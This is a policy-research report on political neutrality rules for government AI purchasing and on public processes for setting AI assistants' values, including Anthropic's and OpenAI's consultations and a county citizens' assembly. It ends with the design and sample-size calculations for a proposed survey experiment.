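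The order lists these concepts in its statement of purpose, but its binding principle concerns manipulating answers in favour of a dogma. A model that explains critical race theory when asked should therefore comply, though a vendor with a large contract at stake may not want to rely on that distinction. Critics sometimes make the order sound stricter than it is. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026), for example, describes it as prohibiting the purchase of models that incorporate these concepts.

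Officials interpret the rules, and GSA's final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". She supported testing for bias but worried that officials could use the label as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. In April, EFF and other civil society groups had submitted comments accusing the administration of trying to "weaponize" federal purchasing to influence AI companies (EFF, 2026).

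Conservatives have reason to share this worry, because a future Democratic administration could use the same clause to treat opposition to affirmative action or doubts about gender identity as unsolicited ideology. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which also opposed the earlier drafts, thinks the final version leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

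Secret tests make it easier for a neutrality rule to favor the current administration. A vendor that doesn't know what officials will measure has to guess what they want, and the safest guess is that they want answers the administration likes.

The Brookings quizzes and the *Washington Post* test show little sign that vendors have done this in the versions the public uses. But vendors can give agencies versions with different instructions, and neither covered those versions.

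### Whether the rules reduce suspicion or move it

Between Pew's two surveys, Democrats' confidence in AI regulation fell, as did distrust among Republicans. Pew did not ask about the order, so nobody can say how much of either change it caused, if any, or whether it moved suspicion from one party to the other. The same period also included a change of president and a broader turn towards deregulation.

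The order has given some people a new grievance. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes a member of Congress who describes "coordinated attacks" on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. A Black user who asks a federal assistant about housing discrimination and gets a vague answer may now suspect that the White House shaped it, even if the vendor changed nothing. A conservative who learns that GSA dropped its ban on partisan judgments after companies objected may suspect that the industry got its way. Someone who distrusts both parties may dislike any government defining neutrality.

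A federal guarantee of neutrality is also unlikely to persuade many skeptics, because most people in both parties doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. A vendor that advertises its compliance may gain no more trust than the economists' society did when it promised to keep politics out of its work. The vendor could also lose trust among people who see the order itself as political.

The rules would be more likely to reduce suspicion if they defined neutrality by a procedure instead of a list of ideas. Agencies could publish their test questions after each round, use new ones for the next, and have people from opposing groups judge the answers. A body that doesn't answer to the White House could choose the questions. Officials drafting such a rule could ask whether they would accept it if their opponents enforced it.

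A survey experiment could test whether certifying an AI assistant as neutral reduces suspicion of it. Researchers could show everyone the same answers, but tell one group that the assistant had passed a federal neutrality test, tell a second that a panel drawn from both parties had approved it, and tell a third nothing. They would then ask whose interests the assistant serves and compare the replies by party, race and trust in government. If the federal label lowered suspicion among Republicans but raised it by as much among Democrats, it would have shifted suspicion from one party to the other rather than reduced it.

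## How to run a public process for setting an assistant's values

A value-setting process is an organised way for the public to influence an assistant's default behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI have each run one with about 1,000 people, and each company kept the final decision. These processes can find rules that most people accept, such as telling the truth, but they tend to leave the most contested questions unanswered. People who distrust the company can also drop out or be outvoted at every step, and the results often don't show it.

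In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains how the two organizations turned the replies into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model, and trained a small model on it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's preferences with the company's Model Spec.

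Participants in both projects worked at a screen and never met. In a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble the population meets, deliberates and makes recommendations. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one in spring 2026. KNKX's local radio report *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) covers it from the first weekend to the final vote. The members advised the county on how to use AI. They didn't set any assistant's values, but a developer could use the same method to do so.

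| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Snohomish County, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | 29 or 40 residents (reports differ) |
| Task | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank four answers and explain why | Hear experts, deliberate, write proposals |
| Contact between participants | Votes on each other's rules | None described | Three weekends together |
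| Standard for a proposal | High agreement in both opinion groups | Internal review | 80% of the vote |
| Final decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | County council |

### Decide what is open to change

Before recruiting anyone, the organisers should publish a list of which rules participants can and can't change. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change rules with higher authority in its Model Spec, and least likely to change platform-level rules. Some rules should stay fixed, since a vote shouldn't be able to make an assistant help with a bioweapon.

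An agenda can exclude the complaint that made people suspicious. Supporters of the QuitGPT boycott object to political donations and a Pentagon contract. If OpenAI invited them to rank answers about immigration, they could not raise either objection, and many would probably decline.

Something similar happened in Snohomish County. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and described herself as "very against AI", wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centres. She said the facilitators kept steering the group back to the assigned subject. The facilitators said they had to focus on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others then wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them to the final report as an appendix.

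Members also discovered that the county was already using several AI tools, including one that helps 911 operators decide what to ask. One member asked why they were there. A developer could avoid some of this resentment by disclosing what it has already decided and letting participants add a subject to the agenda if, say, a fifth of them ask for it.

### Recruit people who would rather stay away

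Anthropic used a survey company to find a sample that resembled American adults in age, gender, income and geography. Anthropic admitted only people who had recently talked about generative AI with friends or family and had also read news about it. In pilot runs without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter made the replies more usable, but it excluded people who avoid the subject, some of whom may do so because they distrust generative AI.

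Anthropic didn't list political party or trust in institutions among the characteristics of its sample. The researchers also chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. So the published analysis can't show whether conservatives, religious believers or people who distrust scientists took part in proportion to their numbers, or how they voted.

OpenAI's participants were originally from more than 50 countries, and about a third lived in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. In Chile or Japan, this requirement probably favours people with more education and more contact with American culture, who may be less likely to see an American assistant as foreign.

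The Snohomish organisers sent letters to thousands of residents and chose members from those who replied so that the group would match the county's population. They provided childcare and paid each member $500. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like* puts the work at roughly 40 hours, so the pay was about $12.50 an hour. That is less than Washington State's minimum wage, but still better than a public meeting, which pays nothing. A facilitator who used to run consultations for a nearby city said the consultations tended to attract older, retired homeowners.

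According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, the county's denser areas lean Democratic and its rural areas lean Republican. Choosing members to match the population on age and address would bring in people from both. It could still miss people who distrust the county, because a resident who thinks the assembly is a sham can throw the invitation away. The organisers may then replace him with a neighbour of the same age and sex who trusts the county, and the group will look just as representative.

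Members can also drop out. KNKX counts 29 members, while New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* and the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* both say 40. None of the three explains the difference. One proposal failed with 79% of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. Some members may therefore have left or missed the final vote, and if so, it matters whether they were the sceptics.

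When recruiting participants, a developer should ask people which party they support and how much they trust institutions, and reserve a minimum number of places for people with low trust. It could ask churches, unions or gun clubs to send invitations, since their members may ignore a letter from a technology company. It should also publish how many people from each group were invited, accepted and stayed to the end.

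### Gather views without narrowing them

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations. Participants saw short statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and voted to agree, disagree or pass. They could also add statements for others to vote on. To show what a useful statement looked like, the organisers started with 21 of their own, including one that favoured free speech over removing offensive content and one that put the needs of marginalised communities first.

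Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of 34 votes per person. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically impossible, leaving 275. It removed, for example, a proposal to restrict AI "from those with a criminal record". Anthropic published the criteria and accepted that reasonable people could disagree with the choices.

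Even so, a participant who already suspects censorship will notice that moderators removed about three quarters of the statements. A rude or clumsy statement can contain a real objection, and people with less education or less practice at writing rules are probably more likely to have their objections removed. Moderators from opposing political groups could share the work and keep a public log of what they removed and why.

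OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of rules. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that the company had chosen because the ideal reply was debatable. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate answers, including three that the researchers had generated to cover different realistic opinions. They also explained their ranking, scored a list of criteria and added their own. This method can reveal disagreements that are hard to see when people discuss abstract rules. For example, two people might both want "balance" on gun control but rank the same four answers in opposite orders. However, participants can only rank the answers they are shown, on subjects the company has chosen.

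In January 2026 OpenAI followed this with CoVal, a project on the reasons behind people's rankings. It started from the prompts in the earlier study and asked participants to rate criteria for judging answers by direction (do this or avoid this) and by importance, up to 10. The ratings help a developer tell whether someone ranked an answer last because it was preachy or because it was wrong.

However, CoVal participants didn't see each other's criteria, so each criterion was rated only by its author, and an unusual idea had no chance to win support as it could on Polis. Suppose a Muslim participant wrote that an answer about divorce should mention religious law. Others might have agreed if they had seen it, but the data would show the idea as one person's preference.

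Discussion gives participants a better chance to reconsider their views. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county from using AI, but came to see that it could help with translation. A software engineer who used AI every day said he had begun to consider its social effects. Both still had to rely on speakers the organisers chose, including university professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. The county executive kept county staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although several members wanted to question them. Letting groups with opposing views each choose some of the speakers would answer the suspicion that the organisers had picked experts to produce a particular result.

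### Combine the views

Majority voting would let a large group write all the rules. To avoid this, Anthropic and its partners scored each statement by its support in different opinion groups. Polis sorts participants by how they vote, so that people with similar voting patterns end up together. It found two groups, one with 708 people and one with 386. The researchers then multiplied the approval rates:

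score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The table compares two invented statements. The last column shows the result if everyone's vote counted equally.

| Statement | Group A (708 people) | Group B (386 people) | Score | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% agree | 40% agree | 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36 | 72% |
| Y | 70% agree | 65% agree | 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455 | 68% |

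Statement X wins a simple vote because the larger group loves it, but statement Y wins when the two groups' agreement rates are multiplied, because both groups find it acceptable. If nobody in one group agrees with a statement, its score is zero however popular it is in the other, so each group has something close to a veto.

Neither X nor Y would have entered the public constitution, where the lowest qualifying score was 0.723. With equal support from both groups, reaching that score would have required about 85% of each to approve. The researchers picked this cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, rather than deriving it from a theory of fairness. Matching the number made the two constitutions easier to compare in training.

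A high cutoff favours statements on which the groups agree. The participants agreed on many subjects, as half of all statements scored 0.70 or more. They thought an AI should be honest and respectful and should present all sides of a situation. The formula removed statements that split the groups, including one that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare.

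The constitution therefore doesn't settle the question that divided the two groups, but a model trained on it still has to answer when someone asks about gun control or mandatory vaccination. Its answer will depend on its training text, its raters and how it interprets vague principles such as fairness, so a group that distrusts those influences has gained little from the process. Organisers should publish the disputed statements, mark them as unresolved and say how the assistant will handle them, for example by presenting the main positions.

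The formula also protects only the groups the software finds. Suppose 50 people in group B share a religious objection to a rule, while the other 336 approve of it. Group B's approval is then 87%, and if 90% of group A agrees, the rule scores 0.78 and passes. The published score doesn't show that the 50 objectors had anything in common. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is accurate within each group, though multiplying the groups' approval rates limits majority rule between them.

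One statement, "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI", failed because its overall support was low. It may have had few supporters, or many participants may have passed on it. Either way, the view persisted, and less than two years later the White House made DEI its leading example of bias in the AI that agencies buy. A developer whose process records only the winning rules would get no warning of this.

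OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked answers according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with people's rankings of the same answers. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

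That is reassuring about the Model Spec as a whole, but the gaps include the subjects on which people are most likely to suspect capture. OpenAI mentions "pairwise preferences" in its list of limits, which suggests that it compared answers two at a time. If so, a ranker that guessed at random would have agreed with people half the time. An average of 80% can also hide an unhappy minority. If nine tenths of participants agreed with the ranker 84% of the time and the rest 44%, the average would still be 80%. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and it left the study of disagreement among participants for later research.

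In Snohomish County, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% to pass. With 29 voters, that meant 24 votes, so any six members could block a proposal. Thirty-five passed, including rules that staff must disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails and that humans must always make the final decision. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department got 79%, one vote short if 29 people voted. The final report lists it among several dozen proposals that had between 50% and 80% support. A value-setting process could do the same and add the objectors' reasons in their own words.

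### Turn the views into rules

People write statements such as "AI should be respectful". Anthropic's training method needs instructions for choosing between two responses, so the researchers changed this one to "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also merged similar statements by hand so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, and ended up with 75 principles. Anthropic says it isn't sure that merging duplicates was right, since keeping them would have reflected majority opinion better.

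Researchers can unintentionally lose a group's meaning when they rewrite its statements. Someone who writes that AI should "always stick with facts" may be thinking of climate change, or of biological sex. Once researchers have merged the statement into a general principle, what it covers depends on the model's training. The organisers could reduce this risk by showing people from each group the final rule with two or three sample answers and asking whether it is what they meant.

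OpenAI tried two ways of drafting changes to the Model Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and checked whether it brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported those changes. The researcher caught subtleties that the automated method missed, such as the importance people gave to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading every response would be impractical with many more participants. OpenAI never showed its final proposals to the participants. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

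Rules written by the public change a model, though perhaps less than the people who wrote them would expect. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

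The model's political lean didn't change measurably. Both models answered survey questions slightly more like liberals than like conservatives. This may be because much of the lean comes from the training text and the human ratings, which were the same for both. A developer shouldn't promise conservatives that a public vote on principles will remove a slant to the left.

When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with public rules explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the model with public rules was more likely to decline to give its own opinion on political survey questions. It seems to have learned to state facts and stay out of disputes about values. The researchers wrote the questions for the first comparison to bring out differences, so it shows that the models can differ but not how often they do.

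### Adopt or refuse

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, which fitted the Model Spec's existing principles, and changes of principle, then reviewed them internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, quotes one clarification that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them.

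Many participants wanted to go further and allow political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this was in line with its intentions but needed more research and safeguards first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of the change and the two refusals.

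OpenAI's refusal on political targeting is easy to defend. Participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time, and a persuasive letter to one voter looks harmless, but a campaign could do harm by sending a different version to each of ten million voters. A sceptic could point out, however, that OpenAI accepted a clarification of what it already believed and rejected a popular change it disliked. Whichever view is right, OpenAI itself judged whether its reasons were good enough.

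Anthropic trained its public model for research. Participants were told in the instructions that they would help make decisions at a leading AI lab, and their votes did have a small effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. That principle came from the part of the public constitution least likely to divide political camps.

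A public process needs losers' consent, meaning that people who didn't get the outcome they wanted still accept the decision as fair. They have more reason to accept it if the developer commits in advance. For example, the developer could promise to adopt every proposal that meets the agreed standard unless, by a fixed date, it publishes a specific safety, legal or feasibility reason not to. An outside panel that distrustful groups helped choose could decide whether the reason is good enough.

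Snohomish County made no such promise. Council members said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law, and one predicted that some would be "crazy and unimplementable". The council honoured the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but there seem to be no public reports of it adopting any of the 35 recommendations since then. Councils work slowly, but assembly members who were already wary of the county's commitment may soon decide they were right.

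### Report back to the people who lost

Anthropic published the votes, the code, both constitutions and a frank list of its judgement calls. OpenAI released its dataset and explained why it rejected the main suggestions it didn't adopt. Researchers can use this material to check much of what the companies did, but most participants won't. Someone who spent an hour voting shouldn't have to read code to find out what happened to her suggestion.

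A developer could send each participant a short personal summary of the rules they supported, how each opinion group voted on them, and which ones it adopted or rejected, with reasons. It should also write to people who dropped out and ask why they left. When the next version of the model is ready, participants could test it on the questions they cared about and report where it breaks the new rules.

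The Snohomish assembly asked for this kind of continuing contact. Its recommendations included regular reports and ongoing dialogue with residents, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an account by Mehr Demokratie, a German campaign group for direct democracy. The assembly also proposed a permanent oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees to classify AI systems by risk and plan audits. Such a board could notice if an adopted rule had no effect. Only an experiment can show whether any of this raises trust among people who didn't take part.

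### Assemblies that the companies don't run

A developer that runs its own process chooses the questions, the participants, the method of counting and how to respond to the result. Someone who believes the company is politically captured has little reason to accept that result, even if every choice was fair. In 2021 the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed giving difficult policy decisions for social media platforms to assemblies of randomly chosen people, so that neither chief executives nor partisan governments would make them. Such assemblies could also decide an assistant's default behaviour.

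Snohomish County's assembly is an example of how to divide the work. The nonprofit Civic Genius ran it, and the council received the recommendations. FIDE North America was to both advise on the design and evaluate the process. Those two jobs would be better separated, because an adviser has a reason to find that its own design worked. A foundation or a levy on several developers could fund an AI assembly, and organisers whom no developer can dismiss could set its agenda.

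An assembly independent of the AI companies can't make them follow its decisions, so it would need either a law or a prior commitment from the developers. It would also need their technical help. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained the public model without working closely with the people who invented the method. The assembly could write the rules, let the developer do the training, and then hire its own testers to check whether the assistant follows the rules.

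Choosing which public to consult would also cause trouble. Americans wrote the 2023 constitution, but ChatGPT and Claude have users all over the world. A global assembly would give Americans a small share of the seats, and many might regard its rules as foreign interference. An American assembly would set the defaults for users in Kenya. OpenAI suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives, which would ease this conflict. But someone would have to decide how many sets to define and which people each one covers, and a group too small to get its own set would still be outvoted.

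## How to test whether public participation reduces perceived capture

No published experiment seems to have tested whether letting some members of the public help set an assistant's values makes everyone else less suspicious of it. Research on mini-publics suggests that it could, especially among people who distrust politicians, but most of the benefit disappears if the sponsor overrules the participants' recommendations. In a Belgian experiment, a government that ignored its mini-public had less support than one that had never consulted citizens. A trial with about 1,570 people in each group could answer the basic question for AI assistants.

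### The claim

The claim to test is that people who distrusted the developer beforehand and took no part in the process see less capture once they learn how the developer set the assistant's values.

The trial should include people who did not take part in the public process, because nearly everyone is in that group. At most about one ChatGPT user in a million took part in OpenAI's process. The trial should also account for prior distrust, because people who already trusted the developer have little suspicion to lose. Finally, it has to measure perceived capture itself, since someone can like the idea of a public vote and still believe that the assistant works for its owner.

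The closest study of AI values questioned only the people who took part. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a method for collecting the values that people want an AI to follow. Participants tended to trust the process and to think their contributions captured what they cared about. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't asked people whether the group consulted was appropriate, which a suspicious outsider might want to know first.

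Such gaps are common in research on attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies. Nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments, which are better at showing what changes a belief.

### Experiments on AI and public decisions

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and then told each of them that all three decisions had gone against their vote. Some participants saw only the result. Before seeing the result, others explored a display that arranged people from opponents to supporters, where they could listen to recordings of those people talking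 about their lives and work. An AI interviewer had also interviewed about half of the participants.

The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. Willingness to abide by it rose by 0.34, but chance could explain that result (p = 0.06). Support for the proposals hardly changed, so greater agreement doesn't explain the rise in trust.

These figures describe people who hadn't given an interview. Among those who had, the gain in trust was only about 0.18, perhaps because they felt more invested in the process and took the defeat harder. The larger gain among people who had contributed less is mildly encouraging for the claim about outsiders. But those people had still voted, and the comparison involved only 44 people who saw the display and 47 who didn't. The people who didn't see it also got almost no explanation of the result, so a plain paragraph of reasons might have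 worked as well as the recordings.

The researchers had also rigged the results by choosing which people appeared in the display, so that most of them seemed to disagree with the participant. Participants therefore came to trust a decision that nobody had really made. A developer could likewise make a process look legitimate without making it fair, and a survey of perceived legitimacy wouldn't reveal the difference.

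Using AI to run the process may put people off. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as recruiting a balanced group or summarising what people said (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). They randomly attributed each task to an AI or a human. Attributing a task to an AI lowered willingness to take part by 0.30 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, and lowered the deliberation's expected quality by about 0.22. The loss was larger among people who considered AI risky, and small or absent among those who saw great benefits in it.

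The German respondents objected to AI summarising and organising arguments, which many specialists consider its most promising use, but not to AI checking facts. OpenAI relied on AI for much the same summarising and organising in its public process. However, the respondents had only read about these uses, and might have minded them less after trying them.

Descriptions of good intentions may also do little to raise trust. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports two experiments in Belgium about government AI for spotting potholes, detecting tax fraud and following crowds at events. Some people read that the government would make its AI's decisions explainable and use it only in citizens' interest. Others read that officials would review the AI's output or check it for discrimination. Their trust and support barely differed from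 those of people who read about none of these safeguards. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers far better.

The Belgian descriptions didn't mention public participation, and everyone also read that independent experts had doubts about privacy, which may have outweighed the reassurance. Still, a developer shouldn't expect much from a paragraph on its website saying that it listened to the public.

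### What outsiders accept from a mini-public

The best evidence on people who did not take part comes from Ireland, where mini-publics have debated abortion and same-sex marriage and most voters have heard of them. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the country should introduce a basic income. Each participant then read about an imaginary decision that went against their own opinion. The researchers varied whether a mini-public had made a recommendation, whether the final decision followed it, and whether parliament or a referendum made that decision. The table shows the effects on two scales from 0 to 10.

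| Feature of the process | Perceived fairness | Acceptance of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-public, recommendation followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Mini-public, recommendation overturned | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Every participant was on the losing side of the decision. They accepted the loss more readily when a mini-public, a group of ordinary citizens, had recommended the outcome than when it had sided with them and been overruled. Similarly, a user who dislikes an assistant's answer might resent it less on learning that a citizens' panel chose the rule behind it. If the panel had wanted the answer he prefers and the company overruled it, the process would probably do little to reconcile him.

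People with low trust in politicians accounted for most of the gains. This is promising because they resemble the distrustful users in the claim. But distrusting politicians isn't the same as distrusting a technology company, and an American who has never heard of a mini-public may need more persuading than an Irish voter.

In an experiment with 3,102 Belgians, Van Dijk and Lefevere's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* found that a mini-public tended to raise political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations, but lowered it below the level for an ordinary decision when the government didn't. An experiment in Ireland found no such harm when a mini-public was overruled. The two experiments measured different things, and Irish citizens may have been more forgiving because Ireland had acted on some famous mini-public recommendations, a record that AI developers lack.

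People also care about who makes the decision, though less than about the decision itself. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts. The researchers randomly attributed each decision to a contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users, and scored its legitimacy from 5 to 25. Each one-unit increase in agreement with the decision added 1.87 points. Experts scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms, the largest gap between any two kinds of decision-maker. Experts also scored higher than juries of users, which the researchers hadn't expected.

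*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2023 on the legitimacy of different bodies for deciding whether online content was harmfully misleading. Participants were all told to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, which removed the influence of agreement on their ratings. On a seven-point scale, panels of three specialists scored 4.2, while the head of the social media company scored 2.8, the same as a coin flip. If people see AI companies the same way, a developer whose chief executive settles disputes has a lot of room to improve its perceived legitimacy.

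Juries of ordinary people scored lower than experts when they had only three members and no qualifications. A nationally representative jury matched the experts if it had 30 members who had passed a news knowledge test and discussed the content together. Expanding it to 3,000 members did not raise its score. Republicans rated the best juries of ordinary people above the best expert panels, Democrats did the opposite, and independents rated them about equally. No single kind of panel is therefore likely to reassure everyone.

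Martel and colleagues had each person rate 20 bodies in a row, which draws attention to differences that a user might never notice in an assistant. Whether content is misleading is also partly a factual matter, so people might rate specialists lower on a question such as whether abortion should be legal.

Neither moderation study varied who convened the panel, so there is little direct evidence that an independent organiser would help. Pan and colleagues expected independence to matter, but participants' written comments cast doubt on whether it was a major reason for their ratings. Many participants cared more that a group rather than one person had made the decision.

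### The fair-process effect and its limits

Psychologists have found that people accept an unwelcome result more readily if they think the procedure was fair, which is called the fair-process effect. In the theory Germann and colleagues describe, fairness is a widely shared norm, so people who consider a procedure fair feel some duty to accept its result. The effect should matter most for losers, since winners tend to be satisfied however the decision was made.

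A chance to speak probably helps less when it has no influence on the result. Pan and colleagues also cite research in which strong moral convictions made people judge the US Supreme Court more by whether they liked its decisions. A user with strong convictions about abortion may not care how fairly a panel chose the assistant's wording. A fair procedure might help more on questions people feel less strongly about, such as whether an assistant should volunteer its opinion about tariffs.

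Another limit is that outsiders can't see for themselves, as participants can, whether the facilitator let people finish speaking. They have only someone's account of it, often the sponsor's. *How minipublics can help democracy*, by Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, suggests that outsiders who see the members as people like themselves are more supportive of a mini-public and its results. For an assistant's critics, that could mean seeing members who share their religion or their distrust of the company, as well as their age and home state.

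### How participation can backfire

If people who distrust the developer decline to join the panel, critics will have good reason to say it is just for show. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that AI moderation could worsen this problem by keeping away people who are wary of AI. Using human facilitators would remove that reason to stay away.

An independent convener might also attract more people who distrust AI companies. Organisers could test this cheaply by sending the same invitation to randomly chosen households, with half the invitations coming from the developer and half from, say, a public library association, and comparing how many distrustful people accept each.

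The sponsor's veto is harder to deal with. If the company keeps it, the process looks like a consultation that the company can ignore, but the public doesn't necessarily want a mini-public to have the last word. Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports that people in experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland were very reluctant to give mini-publics real power, and wanted safeguards such as a large membership or a large majority for recommendations. Support for powerful mini-publics was higher among people who distrusted politics but trusted other citizens.

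A binding commitment might satisfy both concerns if it covered only certain subjects and only rules that won a large majority. A contract with the convener could penalise the developer for breaking its promise. Referendums did better than mini-publics in Ireland, so the developer could also put the panel's proposals to a vote of all users. But an online vote would need protection from fake accounts and organised campaigns, and people who had already stopped using the assistant would have no say.

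Rejecting the public's proposals can also confirm critics' suspicions. Germann and colleagues note that France's government rejected 53% of the recommendations from its citizens' convention on climate and modified another 37%. A developer that invites proposals about how its assistant answers political questions, then rejects the popular ones, gives critics examples to cite. If it hides the rejections, it risks worse publicity when someone finds them.

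The usual remedy for a refusal is to publish the reasons, and people do ask for them. One of Fulay's participants complained that "the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. Another wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". But none of these experiments tested whether giving reasons repairs the damage from a refusal. A specific reason, such as evidence that a proposal would help scammers, might repair it, while a vague reference to safety could sound like an excuse.

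### The missing trial

Researchers would show every participant the same answers from an AI assistant and randomly assign each participant to one of five accounts of who set the assistant's rules. Only the account would differ between groups. The answers should cover both questions of value and settled facts, and include some that each participant will dislike, because legitimacy matters most when people disagree.

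| Account | Who ran the process | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody: company staff wrote the rules | The company |
| B | The company | The company |
| C | The company | The public panel |
| D | An independent organisation | The company |
| E | An independent organisation | The public panel |

Comparing account A with the others would show whether participation helps. Comparing B and C with D and E would isolate the effect of who convenes the panel, and comparing B and D with C and E would isolate the effect of giving it real power. Accounts B and D should also mention that the company rejected a few of the panel's proposals. Half of their readers would see the company's reasons, to test whether explaining a refusal helps.

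It is difficult to test this without misleading participants. Researchers can invent a developer and explain this afterwards, but participants will have no existing grudge against an invented company. They could instead name a real developer and tell participants only true things about it, as DiGiuseppe and Robison did in their experiment on bias warnings, but no major developer has yet let a public panel make the final decision. Researchers could sensibly test all five accounts with an invented company first, measuring distrust of AI companies in general, and then repeat the successful ones after a real developer has run such a process.

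The researchers should ask people about their party and their trust in AI companies and institutions in a separate survey a few weeks before the test, so that the questions don't make them wary during it. They should also ask distrustful people whether they suspect a political camp, a company or a government. A Democrat who objects to a company's donations and a Republican who thinks its staff are progressive may react differently to the same panel.

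The main question should be whose interests the answers serve, on a scale from "only its users'" to "only somebody else's". The five questions from the moderation studies would measure legitimacy: whether people are satisfied with how the body handled the decision, trust it, consider it fair, want the company to keep using it, and think it should have the authority. Participants should also rate the slant of each answer. If perceived capture falls while perceived slant stays the same, the account has changed what people believe about the motive but not how they read the answers. A question from DiGiuseppe and Robison about trusting chatbots "to give you reliable information on topics you care about" would allow a comparison with their bias warnings.

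### How many people the trial needs

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable target. It is the size of the loss of trust in chatbots after the strong bias warning, and if half the public were above some level of suspicion, it would bring about four people in every hundred below it. The number of people needed for each account is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. With d = 0.1, the result is 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570.

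Comparing the effect in two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, takes far more people than measuring the overall effect. Each group contains half the sample, which doubles the uncertainty (measured as variance) of its result, and subtracting one group's result from the other's doubles it again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large.

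| Question | Size of effect or difference | People per account | Total for two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the account change perceived capture? | 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
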